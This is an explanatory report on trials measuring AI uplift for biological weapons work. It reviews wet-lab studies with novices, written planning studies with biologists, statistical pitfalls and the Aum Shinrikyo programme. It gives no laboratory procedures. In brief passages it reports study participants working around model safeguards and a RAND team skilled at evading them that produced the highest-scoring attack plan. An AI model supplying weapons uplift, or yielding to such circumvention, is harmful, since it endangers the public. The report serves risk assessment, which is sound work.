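Every plan contained critical errors, so a score of 63 per cent does not mean a 63 per cent chance of success. In the earlier trials, one Anthropic employee scored 91 per cent, but even the best plan included mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. In the later trial, participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors, but they all still made some.

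Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, and each person's chance of getting a step right equals the average score in the trial. The chance of getting all ten right would be about one in a million with the internet alone and about one in a hundred with Opus 4. Relative uplift would be around 10,000, but absolute uplift would be only one percentage point. If instead every plan fails at the same step, uplift is zero even if people do much better on the other nine. We can't tell from the average scores which case is closer to the truth.

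These trials suggest that newer models help more. Opus 4 helped more than its predecessor on the same marking scheme. Anthropic also contrasts its results with a similar experiment from 2023, which found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without models. But the groups in these trials were small, and their members had a version of Claude that ordinary users could not get.

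### Explicit knowledge without materials

People without models could find much of the same published knowledge as people with them, but most couldn't use it. One wrote that the sources they found were far too complex to understand, and another watched a whole video course to learn how one piece of software worked. Models are very good at helping people use published knowledge, so the evidence for uplift in explicit knowledge is strong, especially for people who start with almost none.

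Other tests suggest that what models write can work in practice. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But when novices did the work themselves in a real laboratory, in the trial reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, models gave them no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks.

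Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may also be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but written tests like theirs can't establish this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, more cautiously treats the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to complete a harmful project.

None of these studies varied participants' money or access to materials. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $28 or $50 an hour and gave the model group free access to models that can be expensive to use heavily. Anthropic's participants planned how to acquire a weapon, but they didn't have to find the money or buy from suppliers, who might have refused them. Anthropic calls written trials much weaker than real-world ones because they leave out access to materials, tacit knowledge and the person's persistence.

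This matters most for absolute uplift. Suppose a novice's chance of having enough know-how were 5 per cent without a model and 17 per cent with one, the accuracies in Zhang and colleagues' study. Given the chances of getting materials in the earlier worked example, the model would raise the chance of success by 9.6 percentage points for a novice with access to materials and by 0.6 points for a novice without it, even if both had received the same marks on the same questions.

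## Novices in a fully equipped laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, tested whether models helped novices do real laboratory work. The main set of tasks was completed by 6.6 per cent of people with only the internet and 5.2 per cent of people who also had models. The participants closely resembled the novice with materials in the earlier worked example, whose hypothetical chance of success rose from 8 per cent without a model to 40 per cent with one.

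### The people and the tasks

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so the group had some scientific background. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in all.

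The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use a model before being assigned to a group.

Five tasks together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last was to measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process.

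Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method and pick what they needed from a stock list that also contained irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. They could not ask anyone for help, because the researchers blocked email and messaging and let them read online forums but not post. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

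### How many people succeeded

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so, and five without.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 4 points |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 14 points |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | −3 points |
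| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 6 points |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 4 points |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1 point |

The p-value for the main measure was 0.759, so there is no sign that models helped people finish. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for relative uplift runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people with models had finished, relative uplift would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they observed without models, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

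The result is more informative about absolute uplift. The interval runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, entirely below Gupta and colleagues' threshold of ten points, so a large absolute gain is unlikely for novices like these with mid-2025 models.

Cell culture showed the largest absolute gain, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 per cent with models and 62.5 per cent without, with a p-value of 0.025, but it would be a mistake to rely on this second result.

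The researchers analyzed results from several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and they tested only for a benefit from models, which makes a low p-value easier to reach.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that a novice with language models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without them, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It is still the best single estimate from the trial, and it is far below the ratios that novices reached on computer-based tests.

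The few successes also tended to come from the same people. Among those with models, 14 completed virus production and 12 completed cloning. If the two had been unrelated, about two people would have completed both, but four did. In the internet group, five people completed both, when chance would again have produced about two. Some novices therefore seem to be much better at this work than others, though the numbers are tiny. If so, multiplying average success rates, as in the worked example, would underestimate how many people complete a whole project.

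### Faster progress

Models did seem to help people get started. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached every step except the last one in cloning. They estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. In cell culture, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts instead of four.

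Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 21 steps are not independent pieces of evidence. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That would be true if people mainly ran out of time, but not if everyone gets stuck at the same late step. In cloning, people with models asked for materials sooner than people without them, but were no quicker to ask for the right ones.

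Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Videos can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to convey in text.

### What forecasters had expected

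The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median predictions for three groups, one of which was "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
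| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median predictions of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were the least accurate, mostly because they expected far too many novices to succeed without a model. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn, although with only 17 virologists the difference could be due to chance.

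Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and reconsidered the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The forecasters had also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of people with models succeeded and 5 per cent of people without, which raised their median estimate to 0.7 per cent. So they thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on much that the trial did not measure.

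After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7 per cent of people with models to succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. These predictions may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

### Did experience change the effect?

Hong and colleagues tested whether models helped some participants more than others. They could do this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Neither prior experience with biology (P = 0.27) nor with language models (P = 0.12) detectably changed the effect.

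The study is very weak evidence that experience doesn't matter. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, 84 per cent of participants scored 10 or lower, and the average was about 5. The study therefore compared people with almost no experience to people with slightly more, and could not show how a trained biologist would have done.

The estimates weakly suggest that the least experienced participants gained more. Overall, models multiplied the odds of success in cell culture by about 1.8. Taken at face value, the subgroup result implies a multiplier of roughly 2.6 for someone with no biology experience and 1.2 for someone who scored 9 on the scale. But the uncertainty is wide enough to include the opposite pattern. People who had used models less before the trial also gained more, if anything. One would expect the opposite if novices mainly lacked practice with models.

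Two other results are relevant to elicitation. People who used the models more heavily or uploaded more images were not detectably more successful at cell culture. Higher scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning did predict success. Each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 1.9, roughly as much as access to models did, and the benefit was similar with and without that access.

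### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

One reading of the trial is that models can explain the work but can't do it. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, takes the trial as support for the view that the remaining hurdles are physical and require skill, equipment and experience. But Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

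Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later went back to the cloning task to find out how much of the failure was due to bad advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The task begins with design choices that people can make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models had requested materials, and 56 of those had requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as though nearly everyone had failed at the bench.

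However, many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt, and found that only 29 had made design choices that could have worked. Of the 77 people, 17 never requested materials, 31 worked from a design that could not succeed, 17 had a workable design but failed anyway, and 12 succeeded. More people failed because of the design than because of what they did afterwards.

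Among people with a workable design, 41 per cent succeeded, compared with 21 per cent of the 56 in the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable design and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who can spot a bad design may also be more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people without a workable design might have failed at the bench even if they had been given one.

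Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected models to help more with cloning than with any other core task. Their planning figures assumed that models would raise the success rate from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent. Cloning was instead the only task on which the model group did worse. Novices who can't check a design have to rely on the model, and in mid-2025 models were often wrong. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. Newer models could therefore help novices considerably more, even without better manual skills, but nobody has yet shown this in a laboratory.

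### What participants did not have to buy

Both groups received a working laboratory with all the equipment and a stock of materials. They were paid by the hour, could repeat failed work at no cost and had some of their samples tested for them. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against concluding that participants could have managed either. The trial removed the barriers of money and procurement for everyone, so its results apply to novices who have already overcome them.

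For novices without a fully equipped laboratory, absolute uplift would probably be much smaller. In the combined statistical model, relative uplift for the three core tasks together is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. An uplift of 1.32 would raise the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate by about 2 percentage points. If novices had only a 5 per cent chance of having enough materials, as in the worked example, the gain would shrink to about 0.1 points.

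Free materials may also have hidden one benefit of models. People with models tended to need fewer attempts. Among those who passed the warm-up, the median was five attempts with a model and eight without. When materials are free, a failed attempt wastes only time. Someone who pays for every attempt might have to give up after two or three, so a model that prevents a few failures could help a poor user more than it would help a participant in the trial.

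Unlike a well-funded user, participants could not consult a colleague, hire a technician or send a photograph to somebody who knew the answer. If a trial added an experienced helper, models might contribute less, because the helper could answer the same questions, or more, because the helper could catch the models' mistakes.

Luca Righetti of METR, who worked on the trial, points out that it directly addressed only the threat of a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The trial cost $1.9 million. He says most of the costs are fixed and adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. Testing novices in a poorly stocked laboratory, however, would require another group of participants.

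### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day exercise with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Participants again received all the materials and equipment, but this time an expert gave them brief guidance when they got stuck.

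On the first attempt, one person without the model and three people with it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three without the model and four with it. A laboratory test then confirmed that two people without the model and three with it had made the intended product. A difference of one person in groups of five is too small to support an estimate of uplift, and the experts' help makes the comparison even harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that the exercise was too easy, because most people without the model managed it.

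The pilot is useful mainly for its observations. An early version of the experiment used a model that could see and speak, on the theory that untrained people would prefer this to text. Most found it distracting and went back to reading. The later model gave better instructions, but people lost time sorting through its long answers.

The researchers also recommend matching a study's conditions to a particular kind of user. To represent a lone person with few resources, they suggest giving participants limited or poor supplies and no new equipment. Neither the pilot nor the larger trial compared such a group with a well-supplied one.

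### Is tacit knowledge a lasting barrier?

These results are relevant to a dispute about how long a lack of tacit knowledge can hold people back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that it is a lasting barrier and that AI does little to lower it.

Her main historical evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent extensive instructions and samples to production plants elsewhere, but the staff there could not make the weapons until the designers came to help. At the plant in Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, producing the anthrax weapon took five years. Even after a team from the institute had filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. The staff worked for a state programme and had money, equipment and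 full written instructions, so a lack of written information did not cause the delay.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives several reasons why better text would not be enough. Some know-how belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when its members separate, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. All of this know-how is harder to build up in covert programmes, because secrecy hinders learning. She also argues that novices can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, which fits what happened in the cloning task.

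In SecureBio's reply, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate how long each kind takes to learn, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
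| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is an obstacle, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. They cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biological systems each year. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not that they can learn it alone, since most of those students had teachers and a laboratory that somebody else maintained.

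The trial supports Jia and colleagues on the basic skills. Most participants who had only the internet passed the warm-up, typically within a few days, and more than half succeeded at cell culture, which people usually learn from a mentor. But few completed all the core tasks. The trial lasted eight weeks of half-days, or about four weeks of full-time work, so it can't show how many would have completed them all in six months.

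The study also provides little evidence about the skills that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers most important. Participants worked in a laboratory that professionals had set up and stocked, so they never had to adapt a procedure to unsuitable equipment or unreliable supplies. Building a good laboratory takes a lot of know-how. Someone with enough money can buy part of it along with the equipment, but someone working with improvised equipment has to supply it themselves.

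Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different project in mind. The Soviet plants had to produce weapons on an industrial scale, while Jia and colleagues consider the simplest thing that could do harm. If they are right that basic skills are enough, novices are more dangerous than many people assume, but a model might not add much to the danger, because persistent novices can acquire those skills without one. If projects also need expert judgement, uplift depends on whether models can supply it. People who already have the basic skills and a laboratory would be best placed to use that help.

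## Trained biologists with and without a model

The novices in Active Site's trial had a laboratory but very little training. Biologists with doctorates have the training and often a laboratory too. A model might help them less, because they have less to learn, or more, because they can tell good advice from bad. Researchers have tested trained biologists several times since 2023, but almost always on written work.

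### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test with 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks on different stages of making and using a biological weapon. The human markers did not know who had used the model.

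GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 points for the students. It raised completeness, or how many of the necessary details an answer included, by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. According to a footnote, the accuracy result would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only measure.

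The experts' accuracy rose about three and a half times as much as the students', but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. By one automated count, which also picked up a few technical errors, refusals occurred in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts'. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology, as we would expect if models complement skill, or because their model refused less, and we can't separate the two explanations using this study.

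The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. About half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did.

Even without these problems, the groups were too small. With 25 people in each half, a gain must be at least 0.7 standard deviations for a one-sided test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and correcting for several comparisons raises that minimum. Comparing the experts' gain with the students' would take even more people.

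The participants found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected. Since biological attacks are rare, OpenAI suggested that the bottleneck was more likely access to a laboratory or expertise in fields such as virology. If so, the experts in the study were much closer than the students to being dangerous, regardless of their scores.

### RAND's planning teams

RAND tested teams instead of individuals and gave them much longer. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three people who each spent up to 80 hours over seven weeks planning a fictional attack. RAND aimed to give every team a strategist, someone experienced in biology and someone experienced with language models. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of two models available in the summer of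 2023.

Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans' feasibility on a nine-point scale. The final score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, which limits how far a strong score on one can make up for a weak score on the other.

All the teams' plans had serious flaws. Plans from teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30 (p = 0.64). The reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1.2 to 0.8 points, so access to a model could have raised scores a little or lowered them somewhat. The comparison group had only four teams, so one unusual team could also shift the result. The lowest-scoring of the four spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise.

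Refusals weaken the study further. One of the models refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. The other answered more freely, but in small pieces that the teams had to check. The result therefore applies to models with their safeguards on, and is only weak evidence of what the same models could have done for someone who had removed them.

Mouton and colleagues also tested three teams with unusual backgrounds, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Their plans scored 1.25 and 2.12, the lowest and third-lowest of the 15. The third team knew a great deal about language models and how to get around their safeguards, but lacked biological or operational experience. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest, although only four experts marked it and it didn't go through a group discussion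 that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The third team's success seems to have come from reading scientific papers carefully, with little help from the model, so it is weak evidence that knowing how to use a model matters more than knowing biology. RAND concluded that a team's score depended more on its members than on whether it had a model. None of the three teams had an internet-only counterpart with the same background, so their scores do not measure how much the model helped.

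Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND's study and another recent experiment had too many limitations to be conclusive. Both RAND and OpenAI tested models that are now several generations old, so the small effects they found are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Biologists using newer models

Anthropic has since tested biologists with much better models of its own and reported the results in its system cards. The participants generally used versions without the usual safeguards, which mostly avoided the problem of refusals, but the groups were even smaller than OpenAI's.

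The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence to write a complete procedure for producing a known virus that is difficult to work with. They had 16 hours. The marking scheme had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Six people had only the internet, 10 had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times on its own, and compared the results with an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5.

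| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than people with only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete one, and even the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. In the earlier trial, relative uplift from Opus 4.5 was about 1.97.

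Biologists had more critical failures with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but this doesn't show that the newer model was worse. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and groups of ten can easily differ by chance.

If the critical failures had been independent of one another, about four of the 12 people with Mythos Preview would have had three or fewer, but at most two did. People may therefore have kept failing at the same difficult steps, which would make those steps a bottleneck, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

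The model did about as well alone as with a biologist, although it had extra tools when it worked alone. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with novices, who often did worse than the models they used. If people mostly copy the model's answers, novices will show the larger uplift simply because they score lower without it.

Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, to work through attack scenarios with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two biologists gave it a 3, meaning that its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

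These specialists consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctorates but without that specialism had the same model and 16 hours to plan, and none produced a plan that graders considered both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed. Neither exercise had a comparison group without the model, so the difference in results doesn't show that the model helped specialists more. Anthropic assumes that experts can find credible routes to serious harm without the model, so it relies mainly on their ratings of how much the model helped.

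Several specialists said that the model helped them most in the areas they knew least about. That would support the view that models substitute for skill, but one of them pointed out that people also find it harder to notice mistakes outside their own field. Experts may therefore overestimate the model's help in areas where they can't check its answers.

### Can a model replace a specialist?

The system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, compares people with different kinds of training more directly. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of those three were world-leading experts on the relevant fungus or on resistance to the disease it causes. The other three were general microbiologists.

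Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

The result is surprising, but it comes from only six pairs. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The same ranking could also occur by chance if specialists were somewhat better on average. Anthropic describes no pairs without the model, so we don't know how large the gap would be without it. The figure of 40 to 95 days is only the graders' estimate. Each generalist also had a partner who was good at elicitation, and many people with the same degree would not have one.

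The chemistry results in the same system card suggest the opposite. Anthropic found that the model gave more help to users who had more scientific expertise and were better at getting good work from it. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better. Anthropic counts them as non-experts because they had no specialist knowledge of weapons, but another study could count people with the same qualifications as experts.

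The two results could both be right. A generalist with a doctorate may know enough to judge most of a model's suggestions, so the model can supply the specialist facts they lack. Somebody with less training may not be able to use those facts at all. Uplift would then be highest for people with intermediate or advanced training outside the exact speciality a project needs.

Five teams also planned biological attacks with Mythos 5. Each had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most parts of the work, and the least for acquisition and production, which depend most on materials and equipment. Every plan had critical gaps. The reports of uplift are the teams' own impressions, without a comparison group, but they fit the idea that materials still limit a team that has enough knowledge.

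Anthropic nevertheless concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It bases this on the trials, expert judgement and tests of the model alone. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the evidence on a later model, agrees that the model probably can't replace the very rare specialists such a project would need. But it warns that Anthropic's finding may rest on fewer than ten experts, including only three for chemistry, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of the model's chemical and biological risks.

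### Why a gain in score can mislead

We can't conclude from comparing these results with those for novices that less specialised people gain more. Anthropic's biologists, for example, had a relative uplift of 1.97 with Opus 4.5, while outside participants in its earlier planning trial had 2.53 with the less capable Opus 4, but the two groups did different tasks under different marking schemes.

Giving everyone the same task would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because the groups would start at different levels. Suppose a project has ten steps and a plan works only if all ten are right. With a model, less skilled people get 50 per cent of the steps right instead of 30, and more skilled people get 90 per cent right instead of 80. The numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that the steps are independent.

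| Measure | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average score | 20 points | 10 points |
| Relative uplift in score | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| Share of errors removed | 29% | 50% |
| Added chance of a fully correct plan | 0.1 points | 24 points |

The less skilled group gains more on the first two measures and the more skilled group gains more on the last two. A ceiling effect partly explains this difference between the measures, since the more skilled group had only 20 points left to gain.

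The points on a scale may also differ in difficulty. The first few points on a virology task might require facts from a textbook, while the last few require noticing an obscure incompatibility between two steps. A gain of one point near the top could then mean much more help than a gain of two near the bottom. OpenAI's marking scheme made this worse because a person who missed an early step could earn nothing for later steps in the same part of the task. A small piece of advice could therefore add many points to one person's score and none to another's.

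The last row of the table is the most relevant to misuse but also the hardest to measure. In the trials with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, nobody produced a complete procedure, so the measured uplift on that measure was zero even though the scores improved.

### In an equipped laboratory

Skilled people with a laboratory can benefit from a model even if its first answer is wrong, because they can test a suggestion, see that it has failed and try another. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that a model had proposed changes to a harmless molecular cloning procedure and scientists had tested them in a laboratory. Some of the changes made the procedure more efficient.

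This is evidence that a model can help a team that already has skill and equipment. But the comparison was between two procedures, so it doesn't show what the same scientists would have achieved without the model. The novices in Active Site's trial, by contrast, did no better at cloning with models than without them. The two projects used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference was due to skill.

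Mediocre advice is more valuable to people who can test many ideas. Suppose each idea has a 5 per cent chance of working if people think of it themselves and a 10 per cent chance if it comes from a model. A team that can afford 20 tests has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one working idea without the model and an 88 per cent chance with it. Somebody who can afford only two tests goes from about 10 per cent to 19 per cent. The model's advice is the same in both cases, but it adds 24 percentage points to the team's chance and 9 to the poorer user's, because the team has the money and equipment to test more ideas. In relative terms the poorer user gains more, with a chance about 1.9 times as high as before, compared with 1.4 times for the team.

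A literature search in May 2026 found no controlled laboratory trial comparing experts with and without a model, and none appears to have been published since. Trained biologists are expensive to recruit, and a trial takes weeks of their time. They also differ greatly in experience and ability, so any difference between two small groups may be due more to who is in each group than to the model.

### Comparing experts with themselves

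A crossover trial reduces this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Each expert does two tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, and their uplift is the difference between the two results. The researchers choose at random which task comes with the model and whether the expert uses it first or second, so that an easier task or the benefit of practice doesn't look like uplift.

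A crossover trial can need far fewer participants than an ordinary trial. Suppose *N* experts take part, their scores have a standard deviation of σ both with and without the model, and the correlation between a person's two scores is ρ. In an ordinary trial that puts half of them in each group, the variance of the estimated uplift is 4σ² / *N*. In a crossover trial it is 2σ²(1 − ρ) / *N*, which is (1 − ρ) / 2 times as large. If ρ is 0.6, a crossover trial with 20 experts is as precise as an ordinary trial with 100.

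The main difficulty is that somebody who learns a better technique from the model during the first task can use it during the second, when they are supposed to be working without help. Their unaided score would then be too high and the measured uplift too low. Researchers can reduce this effect by choosing tasks that need different techniques, but such tasks are harder to match in difficulty. They can also analyse the first task separately as a check, though that loses most of the gain in precision.

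A crossover trial with experts alone would show how much a model helps them, but not whether it helps them more than it helps novices. To compare the two groups, novices would have to do the same tasks under the same conditions. If everyone also did one pair of tasks in a well-stocked laboratory and another in a poorly stocked one, the trial could measure the effect of equipment too.

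## Procurement and logistics, from Aum Shinrikyo to today's controls on materials

Participants in the laboratory trials were given their materials, and those in the planning studies only had to produce a plan. Neither kind of study shows whether a user could buy what a project needs, find somewhere to use it and keep the work secret. Real weapons programmes had to do all three. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make biological and chemical weapons between 1990 and 1995. It had plenty of money, its own buildings and members with science degrees. Its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody, and its attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin killed far fewer people than it might have.

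Most of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had caused casualties. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* and adds his own interpretation.

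### What Aum's money bought

By 1995, Aum had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the members included top students in scientific and technical fields, who gave the cult much of their wealth, time and expertise. Bleek reports that Aum was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The cult bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. US Senate subcommittee staff who investigated Aum in 1995 found that it had bought chemicals and equipment through front companies.

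Money also paid for labour and time. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making. After botulinum toxin failed in 1990, the cult could afford to try anthrax in 1992 and botulinum toxin again in 1993. Someone funding the work from a salary would probably have had to stop after the first failure.

Money was less useful for getting the organisms. Aum seems to have largely avoided the legitimate collections that supply scientists, presumably because investigators could have traced an order after an attack. It tried and failed to steal an anthrax strain from a laboratory, and then a sympathiser gave it access to a weakened strain used in vaccines. Danzig and colleagues suspect that the head of the biological work got this strain from a contact at his old university, in which case a personal connection helped the cult more than its money did.

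### What money did not buy

Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for both biological failures is that Aum never had a dangerous strain. The cult tested its supposed botulinum toxin on mice, which stayed healthy, and a man who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned did not become ill. The cult released it anyway. It later began to mass-produce anthrax without any evidence that its strain could hurt people.

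The head of Aum's biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, so an outsider might have called him an expert, but he lacked practical experience with bacteria. According to George Mason University's summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research, even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into expertise in weapons. Danzig made a similar point when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published his study. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

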